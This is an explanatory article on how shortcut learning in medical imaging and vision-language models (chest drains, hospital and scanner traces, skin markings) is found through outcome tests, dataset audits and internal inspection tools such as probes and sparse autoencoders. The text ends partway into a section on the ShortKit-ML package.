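# Auditing medical vision-language models for hidden shortcuts with internal inspection tools

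## What shortcuts are and how a medical vision-language model works

A medical vision-language model (VLM) processes medical images and text together. Given a chest radiograph, it may answer a question about the image, draft the radiologist's report, or score how well a sentence describes the image. These models, like earlier image-only classifiers, often score well on test images, but the score alone is not enough to tell what a model is responding to. It may be responding to the disease or to something that tends to accompany the disease in the data, such as a chest drain, the noise of a particular scanner, or the phrasing of a question. A model that relies on such a cue has learned a shortcut, and it can fail on patients who have the disease without the cue.

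The usual check, outcome-based validation, judges a model only by its results on patients or test cases. Interpretability tools instead examine the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. It is an open question whether these tools can find, before deployment, a shortcut that outcome-based validation would miss.

### Shortcuts and confounders

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new images with the same layout correctly but does no better than guessing once the shapes move, because it learned location instead of shape.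 An ordinary test set would never expose this, because researchers usually make one by setting aside a random part of the same data, which contains the same coincidences as the training images.

In medical imaging, a shortcut is a cue that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the available data, but that is not evidence of the disease. A cue that the model ignores does no harm. Whether a cue counts as evidence depends on the task. For example, a chest tube may itself be the finding the question asks for, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedQA-MM*, an audit of exam-style questions about medical images.

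A confounder is a factor associated with both the image and the label, and it can create a shortcut. For example, a hospital may treat the sickest patients and also use an unusual scanner that leaves a mark on its images. Because disease is more common among that hospital's patients, the mark predicts disease. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the stricter definition from causal research, in which a confounder is a common cause of two things. Treatment counts as a confounder only under the looser definition, because a treatment such as a drain is a consequence of the disease.

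The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Drains and collapsed lungs are correlated in the world because doctors treat collapsed lungs with drains, so collecting more images from the same wards would not remove the correlation.

Ordinary training does not discourage such cues. For an image *x* with correct label *y*, the standard loss is −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all training images. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in a patient who has one, the loss is about 0.05, whether the model relied on the lung or the drain. Models also tend towards a shortcut when it is easier to learn, or less noisy, than the relevant features, according to *Navigating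 Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. A drain is likely to be easier to learn because it casts a sharp bright line, while the edge of a small pneumothorax can be very faint.

### An invented example: the drain detector

The numbers in this example are made up, but real classifiers have been documented relying on chest drains. Of 1,000 chest radiographs, 100 show a pneumothorax, and 80 of those also show a chest drain. Of the other 900, 18 show a drain. A hypothetical "pneumothorax model" detects drains perfectly and does nothing else.

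| Group | Radiographs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 80 | 80 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | 0 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 18 | 0 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 882 | 882 |

It flags 80% of diseased patients (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of healthy ones (its specificity), for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. But it misses all 20 untreated patients. An alert would matter most for them, because the patients with drains have already been diagnosed.

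A common summary score is the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5. The drain detector's AUROC is 0.89 on the full set but falls to 0.49 when the 20 untreated patients are the only positives. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where it does worst, is 0%.

A real model would probably use the cue along with some genuine evidence of disease, which makes the fault harder to spot. If the model in this example also caught 10 of the 20 untreated patients, its sensitivity would rise to 90%, but it would still miss half of that group. Worst-group accuracy would expose the problem, but only if somebody had recorded which radiographs contain drains. Internal inspection is most attractive when nobody has recorded the cue or thought of it.

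### Three kinds of model

Much of the evidence about shortcuts comes from models that are not full VLMs, and a result for one design may not hold for another.

The simplest design is a vision encoder followed by a classifier. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the classifier turns those numbers into a score for each finding. In *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder called RAD-DINO on 838,000 chest radiographs without any text. During training, the encoder predicted representations of masked patches and matched small crops of an image to views of the whole. The researchers then froze the encoder and fitted a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results.

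The scores here are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise what share of flagged cases are real as the model flags more of the true ones (100 is perfect). RAD-DINO scored 80.1 for pneumothorax and 90.8 for chest tubes, while the best encoder trained with text scored 74.9 and 58.2. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) hypothesises that the gap on tubes is large because image-only training favours features that follow continuous curves, whereas radiology reports often omit devices and so teach a text-trained encoder little about them.

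These scores show that the numbers RAD-DINO's pneumothorax classifier receives represent drains very well, but not that the classifier uses this information. If most of the positive training cases have already been treated, the fitted weights can use it.

An image-text matching model has two encoders, one for images and one for text, whose outputs are lists of equal length. MedCLIP, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MedCLIP*, is a chest X-ray model of this type. For each image and sentence, the researchers listed the medical findings attached to each as vectors **l**_img and **l**_txt, and set the target similarity to the cosine between them:

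*s* = (**l**_img · **l**_txt) / (‖**l**_img‖ ‖**l**_txt‖)

Training then pulled the similarity of the two encoders' outputs towards a normalised version of that target. To diagnose a new image, a user writes a description of each candidate disease, and the model picks the description closest to the image. On a test with five equally common findings, one version of the model was right 59.4% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

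The training target pairs an image with the word "pneumothorax" without indicating which part of the image the word describes. If most images paired with the word contain a drain, the image encoder can meet the target by placing images with drains close to the word. The user's sentences also affect the result because they define the classes, so describing the same disease differently can change the diagnosis.

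The most complex design generates text. MedGemma, an open model family from Google, feeds images through an encoder called MedSigLIP into a language model, which writes its answer piece by piece. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google first tuned the encoder on over 33 million medical image-text pairs, then readapted the language model to it, and finished by training on a larger model's outputs and by reinforcement learning. Each stage uses its own data and so could introduce its own shortcuts. MedGemma 1.5, released in 2026, has the same architecture, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) states that Google kept the encoder frozen while training the language model further. An audit of what the older encoder represents should therefore still hold for the new version, but an audit of how the language model uses those representations would need to be repeated.

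MAIRA-2, built at Microsoft (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024), writes chest X-ray reports. It connects a frozen, retrained RAD-DINO image encoder to a language model through a small adapter network. Besides the current image, it can take a side view, the previous image and report, and the referring doctor's reason for the examination. The text inputs can reveal the finding. For example, a note reading "follow-up after drain insertion" would make pneumothorax likely even without the image. Bannur and colleagues write that the model may be "exploiting shortcuts available in the report sections".

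### Shortcuts in the wording

When a model takes text as input, the question can contain the cue. In the MedQA-MM audit, Wang and colleagues tested 13 open-model configurations on multiple-choice questions about medical images. Average accuracy was 62.63% with the full input, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options. In some questions, the correct option stood out because it was longer or more specific than the rest. When the researchers evened out the option lengths in 306 of these questions, keeping the medical content and the correct answer, accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points.

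How well a model can answer from the text alone depends on the questions. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) reports text-only accuracy of 11.5% to 33% on two older radiology question sets, but *NeuroQA* (2026) cites work in which leading VLMs kept 70% to 99% of their accuracy on medical image questions when the images were removed.

Medical VLMs can change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked nine VLMs the same chest X-ray questions in different words, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?". Between 3% and 37% of answers flipped, depending on the model and dataset. But a model may give consistent answers because it barely uses the image. On one set of questions, MedGemma-27B flipped about half as often as the smaller MedGemma-4B, but it also gave the same answer 85% of the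 time when a blank grey image replaced the radiograph, compared with 66.4% for MedGemma-4B. Some of this agreement is expected even if a model does use the image, since a model that answers "no" by default to a blank image will often match its own correct "no" to the radiograph.

### Activations, neurons and features

An activation is the set of numbers that a model computes internally for one input at one layer. According to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), MedGemma-4B's encoder turns each image into 256 tokens, the units a language model processes, and its language model has 34 layers, each of which computes 2,560 numbers per token. One image therefore produces about 655,000 numbers at every layer.

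A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and its output is one number in the activation. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025), a study of MedCLIP's image encoder, starts from the view that networks represent more things than they have neurons, so several things share the same neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Because of it, drains and collapsed lungs may not each have their own neuron. Auditors therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something in the input and may span many neurons.

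Three tools for finding such patterns come up repeatedly. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a property, such as the presence of a drain, can be read from the activations. A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which a named concept becomes stronger. Auditors use it to estimate how the model's answer would change with more or less of that concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as a few features from a large learned dictionary, which can reveal cues that nobody had thought to name. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) treats SAEs as a source of hypotheses about failures and warns that SAEs cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

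### Encoded is not the same as used

Information can be readable inside a model without affecting its answer. For example, a patient's sex can be predicted from RAD-DINO's output with 99.6% accuracy, but this does not show whether a pneumothorax classifier built on that output uses the information.

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) tested the difference on an image classifier that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. The researchers froze the trained network and fitted a probe to its final activations to predict the scanner model. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.914, which showed that the activations clearly encoded the scanner model. The researchers then compared the probe's weights with those the classifier uses for its own decision. The cosine between them should be far from zero if both use the same directions in activation space, but it was close to zero,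 as for unrelated tasks. As a check, the researchers planted a shortcut by rebuilding the training set so that most images of each body part came from one scanner, and the alignment rose.

That is good evidence, but not proof, that the original classifier barely used the scanner. A scanner may shift the activations in several directions, and the probe's weights identify only one way of reading the scanner from them. A more direct test would be to change the scanner information and see whether the answer changes.

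A correlation between an image feature and the model's answers also does not show that the model uses that feature. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that detects pneumonia only from cloudy areas in the lungs. An auditor tests it on images from a hospital where a marker in the corner of the film happens to accompany pneumonia. The model's answers will correlate with the marker, but adding or removing the marker would not change them.

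A VLM can also fail to use information about the disease that its vision encoder has captured. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, compared MedGemma-4B with its own encoder on photographs of skin conditions. When the encoder matched images directly to disease names, it outperformed the full model on all four datasets, by an average of 10.26 percentage points. When the researchers masked the lesion in 200 images, the full model still offered a diagnosis for 88% of them, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. That share fell to 28% when they asked the model to describe the visible features before deciding. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so an audit of what a VLM uses holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

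## Shortcut failures documented in clinical imaging

Shortcut cues can enter a medical image through the patient's treatment, the imaging equipment, marks that staff add, or characteristics of the patient and the hospital. These sources overlap, but an auditor can use them as a checklist when looking for shortcuts.

The evidence for the suspected shortcuts varies in strength, and is strongest when researchers change the cue and the model's answer changes. A gap in accuracy between patients with and without the cue is weaker evidence, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Showing only that a model can read the cue from an image is weaker still. The studies below tested image classifiers, vision encoders and image-text matching models, but none tested a VLM that generates text.

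### Treatment

The invented drain detector has a real counterpart. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier for ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

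The researchers also tried to find the problem automatically. They took each pneumothorax image's activation from just before the network's final scores and grouped images with similar activations into clusters. In the cluster with more errors, 17% of images had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with fewer errors. In this early case, internal activations helped reveal a shortcut, although a person still had to inspect the clusters and recognise the drains. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method did not separate the groups that mattered.

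A gap of this kind does not prove that the model relies on drains, because pneumothoraces with a drain might be easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) helps to rule out that explanation, reporting that classifiers were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, both in patients with the disease and in patients without it. A patient without a pneumothorax has no collapsed lung to see, so the drain, or something that accompanies it, probably raised the classifiers' confidence.

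Image-text matching models show a similar gap. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them, including MedCLIP, without any further training. For each radiograph, the researchers compared how well the image matched a short phrase naming the disease and how well it matched "Chest No Findings". They scored the models once on pneumothoraces with drains and once on pneumothoraces without. Their main measure was an adjusted area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC):

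AUPRC_adj = 1 − log(AUPRC) / log(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of images that show the disease. Random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1, whatever the value of *p*.

Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when drains were present. According to the paper's abstract, all six did worse without drains, but in its results CXR-CLIP is an exception. CXR-CLIP's performance had little room to fall, since its AUROC for pneumothorax on another dataset was 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

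The drain labels behind these figures are questionable. Human annotators had marked drains only in images with a pneumothorax, so Sourget and colleagues trained a network to label the rest. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined five images in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* and found drains in three that were labelled as having none. That sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but the network also labelled 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax as having a drain, which seems high.

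Pedersen and colleagues used the same labels to test a linear classifier trained on MedCLIP's frozen image encoder. Its AUROC was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without them. This 0.028 gap is much smaller than the 0.17 gap Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found on images from the same collection. Differences in both the labels and the models may explain this, so an auditor cannot assume that a gap measured on one model holds for another.

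Testing at a new hospital may not reveal this shortcut, since doctors there use drains too. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warn that a model relying on signs of common medical practice may do well at other hospitals and still be of little clinical use. In an emergency department, for example, patients with a pneumothorax often arrive before they have a drain.

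### Hospitals, scanners and cameras

In their main experiments, Zech and colleagues studied a cue that changes between hospitals. They trained pneumonia classifiers on chest radiographs from NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them externally on images from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

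A pneumonia model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined score can be higher than both because telling the hospitals apart also raises it. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases from the two hospitals but only 20% of the images without pneumonia, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

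The drop in Indiana could have other causes, such as differences in how the hospitals labelled pneumonia. The researchers therefore built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
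|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the models did better on images from the original hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the figures there are uncertain by up to about 0.1 in either direction. The pattern is still strong evidence that the models relied on which hospital an image came from.

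A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but cropping it out would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

The problem can also arise within one hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 portable radiographs in a Mount Sinai test set came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could use the department as a cue. The departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed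 this only when they looked through the images by hand.

Even two machines of the same model can leave different traces in their images. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) compares four units of one commercial system for photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique in which laser pulses make tissue emit ultrasound. The units differed in laser energy, sensor noise and damaged sensors. After the researchers corrected the images for known faults, a network could still identify which of two units had taken an image, with an AUROC of 1.0. On patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, the AUROC was 0.98 with several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

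The researchers then trained classifiers to detect peripheral artery disease, which restricts blood flow to the legs. They selected the training images to control the correlation between device and disease, φ, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when the device determines the label. At φ = 0, the classifier's performance was stable across test sets. At φ = −0.5, it did well on test images with the same correlation and steadily worse as the correlation weakened or reversed. For groups of equal size, a correlation of that strength means 75% of the people imaged on one device are ill, compared with 25% on the other. This classifier tended to label people imaged on the first device as ill and those imaged on the second as healthy. Some bias was already evident at a correlation strength of 0.25.

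This shortcut was introduced deliberately. In the original data, one unit had imaged 67 healthy people and 81 patients, and the other had imaged 73 healthy people and 71 patients, so the device was only weakly associated with the disease. The experiment shows how readily a classifier can learn to rely on hardware, but not that a working system does so. The two units were also different versions of the same product, which may explain part of the difference between their images.

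Encoders for ordinary photographs pick up comparable traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed a standard set of photographs so that each category of object tended to have its own compression setting. As they strengthened that link, the models did better on test images with the same link and worse on the original test images. The models also became more sensitive to traces that the researchers had not linked to the categories, such as those left by the make of camera.

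In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on captioned photographs, using the matching method behind many image-text models. When camera settings correlated more strongly with caption topics, differences between cameras interfered more with recognising what the photographs showed. None of these models was medical, so the results are a reason to check medical encoders for scanner traces, but not evidence that medical encoders rely on them.

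An auditor can sometimes find a confounder without running a model. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes a pooled set of retinal photographs in which all images of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, came from a source whose images were 1,024 pixels wide. Images in the other six categories came from sources whose images were 512 pixels wide. A rule based only on width was right for 11,221 of 11,223 images. A high score on that pooled set is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned to recognise the disease.

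### Marks on the image

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with ink before removing it. Julia Winkler and colleagues tested how these markings affect a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). The ink raised the melanoma scores of benign moles, causing more false alarms, according to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). This may be because ink was more common on melanomas in the training images.

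Other marks can make cancer look harmless. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, worked with a public collection of skin images in which 46% of the benign images contained a coloured calibration patch. None of the 2,506 malignant images did. The researchers trained a standard classifier on this collection and then edited the test images, painting skin over the patches in benign images and adding patches to malignant ones. For a set *B* of malignant images, they measured the average change in the model's output:

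(1 / |*B*|) Σ | *P*(malignant | image with added patch) − *P*(malignant | original image) |

The researchers also counted how many diagnoses changed. To check whether the painting itself caused the changes, they painted over random areas of images without patches and compared the outputs. The classifier relied partly on the patches to call a lesion benign, and adding patches to malignant images significantly increased misdiagnoses. The researchers had trained only the classifier's final layers and kept its pretrained encoder frozen, so the shortcut arose without the encoder learning from the biased images.

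Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups took the positive and negative images in their training sets from separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took 408 positive radiographs from a collection of journal figures and other online images, and the negative ones from NIH, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the label. Their classifiers did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain.

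The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on the Spanish images, and the drop remained when the researchers counted only Spanish images with visible signs of COVID-19 as positive. Models trained on the Spanish data, where both classes came from one region, showed a similar drop when tested on the other dataset.

Heat maps of the classifiers often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of a radiograph, which differed in style between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether these markers affected predictions by swapping them between positive and negative images. A marker from a positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one from a negative image lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds significantly less. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an image also raised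 the odds, which suggests that the classifiers relied on how staff had positioned the patient.

The difference in positioning existed in both datasets, and networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in either one. Some of the performance that remained on external images may therefore also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. External testing can miss a cue that hospitals share, even though it can expose one that differs between them.

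### Patient and hospital characteristics

How a hospital handles a case can also predict the diagnosis. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients. From the images alone, they predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.78, as well as five patient traits and 14 details of the hospital's process, including the scanner model (AUROC 1.00) and whether a doctor had ordered the image as a priority (0.79).

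To test whether the fracture classifier relied on such information, the researchers varied which patients without fractures were in the test set. The AUROC was 0.77 when they chose these patients at random, 0.76 when they matched them to the fracture patients by age and sex, and 0.67 when they also matched them by body mass index, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, close to chance, when they matched hospital variables as well.

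A classifier that recognised broken bones should have kept most of its score. The result is therefore good evidence that the model relied on this group of variables, although it does not show which of them mattered. The test required detailed records for each image but no access to the model's internals.

Badgeley and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on another group's hip fracture model, with fewer variables available for matching. The model's AUROC stayed at 0.99. Models do not always rely on the shortcuts that confounders in hospital data make possible.

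The evidence on race mostly concerns whether models can detect it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can identify a patient's recorded race from medical images. According to Sourget and colleagues, models can do this even when the images are heavily corrupted.

Sourget and colleagues looked for similar information in their six image-text models. From each model's image encodings, a small neural network could predict race with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, and sex with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.97. Two-dimensional plots of the same encodings showed no clear grouping by race, sex or age, so an auditor who looked only at the plots would have missed this information. The researchers caution that these results are not enough to conclude that the models use these attributes as shortcuts. Diagnostic performance differed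 between age groups, and the gaps by sex and race were generally smaller.

Models that predict race from medical images may themselves depend on a shortcut. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well to other institutions, and seemed to rely on known confounders.

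Food Manufacturing's *AI Thought Knee X-rays Show if You Drink Beer* describes a study of more than 25,000 knee X-rays. Models appeared to predict whether a person drank beer, which a knee X-ray does not show. An auditor can use the same idea to check for confounders. If a model can predict something the image should not reveal, the data probably contain one.

*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers of peripheral artery disease also used sex as a shortcut in photoacoustic imaging. In the later hardware study, Bender and colleagues measured how strongly the images depended on sex and on the device, with 0 meaning no dependence. After correction, the value for sex rose from 0.067 to 0.103, and the value for the device fell from 0.440 to 0.189. The device was the stronger confounder, and an audit limited to demographic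 groups would have missed it.

### Approved products and harm to patients

Of these studies, only the one on surgical ink identifies the model it tested as an approved medical device. None documents harm to a patient, but none was designed to detect it. The studies measured how models performed on images and did not follow patients whose care depended on the output.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve a model like their pneumothorax classifier because of its overall score, even though it does much worse on untreated patients. The melanoma classifier would be more likely to cause harm through false alarms, which could lead to unnecessary worry or surgery.

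### The list of suspects

People found several of these cues by looking at images, as the radiologist did with the drains. Looking is less likely to reveal faint sensor noise or compression traces. The table lists the main suspected cues and the strength of the evidence for each.

| Suspect | Type of model tested | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Image classifiers and image-text matching models | Accuracy gaps; in classifiers, also higher scores with a drain when there was no disease |
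| Hospital | Pneumonia classifiers | Reliance shown by changing only the pneumonia rates at each hospital |
| Department within a hospital | Image classifier | Readable; reliance not tested |
| Individual imaging device | Photoacoustic classifiers | Reliance shown for a planted shortcut |
| Camera and image compression | Encoders for ordinary photographs | Reliance shown outside medicine |
| Surgical ink | Approved melanoma classifier | Higher melanoma scores for benign moles with ink |
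| Calibration patches | Skin cancer classifier | Reliance shown by adding and removing patches |
| Side markers and patient positioning | COVID-19 classifiers | Reliance shown by editing the images |
| Patient traits, scanner and urgency of the order | Hip fracture classifiers | One model fell to chance after matching; another did not change |
| Race | Image classifiers and image-text matching models | Readable; reliance not shown |

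## Preparing an audit: access, suspected shortcuts and test images

Before testing anything, an auditor should write down the clinical claim under audit, the cues the model might use instead of signs of the disease, the harm that relying on each cue would cause, and the result that would count as failure. The more groups an auditor compares, the more likely it is that a gap will appear by chance. An auditor who runs independent tests on ten harmless cues, each at the 5% significance level, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

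### Writing the plan

The claim should name the patients and the use, for example "flags pneumothorax in emergency patients who have not yet been treated". That wording rules out a test set full of inpatients with drains. The auditor then chooses a measure based on the suspected harm. If a pneumothorax model relies on drains, it will miss untreated patients, so the auditor measures sensitivity in that group. If a melanoma model relies on surgical ink, the likely harm is unnecessary surgery, so the auditor counts false alarms on benign moles with ink.

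*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, recommends setting a minimum performance for every subgroup in advance and blocking deployment for any subgroup that falls below it. None of the studies it reviewed had done so. The rule should also allow for uncertainty. If the minimum sensitivity is 80%, a model could pass when the whole 95% confidence interval is above 80% and fail when the whole interval is below. The plan should state what happens when the interval includes 80%, which will often happen with small subgroups.

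An audit's result can depend on which measure it uses. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on frozen vision encoders. At one hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly between race groups in 107 of them, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 radiographs without the finding. None had a significant gap in AUROC, so an audit that used only AUROC would have missed the problem.

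The auditor should also fix the model version, the decision threshold and, for a VLM, the prompt, since changing any of these can change the result.

### What each level of access permits

An embedding is the list of numbers that an encoder produces for an image. Some suppliers may share embeddings without sharing the model itself.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
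| Answers only | Compare error rates between groups; edit an image or question and see whether the answer changes | Changes in confidence too small to alter the answer |
| Answers with probabilities | Also rank cases, try other thresholds and measure small shifts in confidence | Everything inside the model |
| Embeddings | Train probes for a drain, scanner or hospital; group similar images | Whether the model's answer uses what the embedding contains |
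| Full weights and gradients | Inspect every layer, compute gradient-based heat maps, switch off components, retrain the model | Usually the training data |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query the system, because the results then reflect how it behaves in practice. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue for access to the model's internals, documentation, code and training data as well. These positions are compatible. If editing a drain out of an image changes the model's answer, that is strong evidence that the model relies on the drain. This test requires no internal access, but the auditor has to suspect the drain first. Documentation, training data and internal inspection can all suggest shortcuts to test, though a hospital may have to negotiate with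 the vendor for access to them.

### Auditing the dataset with G-AUDIT

Before examining any model, an auditor with access to the data can check whether the data make a shortcut possible. Mathias Unberath's group at Johns Hopkins University and scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed G-AUDIT, a tool for this check. It scores each recorded attribute, such as the patient's sex or the year of the image, on utility and detectability (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025).

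Utility measures how much the attribute *A* reveals about the diagnosis *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains when the attribute is known. In the invented set of 1,000 radiographs, 80 of the 100 images with a pneumothorax and 18 of the other 900 showed a drain. Knowing whether an image shows a drain reduces the uncertainty from 0.469 bits to 0.206 bits, a reduction of 56%. G-AUDIT also rescales this measure and corrects it for chance.

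Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The researchers divide the dataset into parts, train a network on all but one, and apply it to the remaining part. They repeat this until every image has a prediction, then measure how much information the predictions give about the recorded values. In tasks where the disease affects the image's appearance, they train separate networks for images with and without the disease.

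An experiment with the tool's forerunner shows why this separation matters. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) labelled some skin images as having an "invisible artifact", more often when the lesion was malignant, but didn't change the images. Networks predicted the non-existent artifact well above chance because they could recognise malignancy. Once the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the artifact no longer appeared detectable. When they added real artifacts, the method detected 32 of 36 combinations of artifact and bias strength. The four it missed all involved light image compression, which barely affected the diagnostic models.

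Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignancy as the label. The year and the image's height and width ranked highest, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities of 0.86 to 0.89. Age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11. Skin colour was more detectable (0.42) but had no utility. The networks could infer the original height and width even after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions.

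Image size probably matters because it reveals the camera or clinic. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a skin cancer dataset from two clinics that used different cameras. One of the clinics mainly treated high-risk patients.

To estimate how much harm a given utility could cause, the researchers added an artificial mark that was easy to detect to the images and varied how strongly it was linked to the diagnosis. They trained models on these images and reversed the link in the test set. When the mark had the same utility as year, height or width, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since real cues are usually harder to detect and a new hospital is unlikely to reverse the link completely.

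G-AUDIT cannot distinguish a shortcut from genuine evidence. Age, for example, affects the risk of skin cancer, so a clinician has to judge each high-ranking attribute. G-AUDIT can also only test attributes that somebody has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would have detected the chest-drain problem automatically, but a radiologist had to label the drains before anyone could measure their effect. G-AUDIT examines only the data, so it cannot show whether a finished model relies on an attribute.

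### Checking embeddings with ShortKit-ML

ShortKit-ML, an open-source package released in April 2026, can examine a trained encoder through its embeddings. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, treat it as a warning sign if an embedding *E* contains information about an attribute *A* beyond what the diagnosis *Y* explains:

I(*E*; *A* | *Y*) > 0

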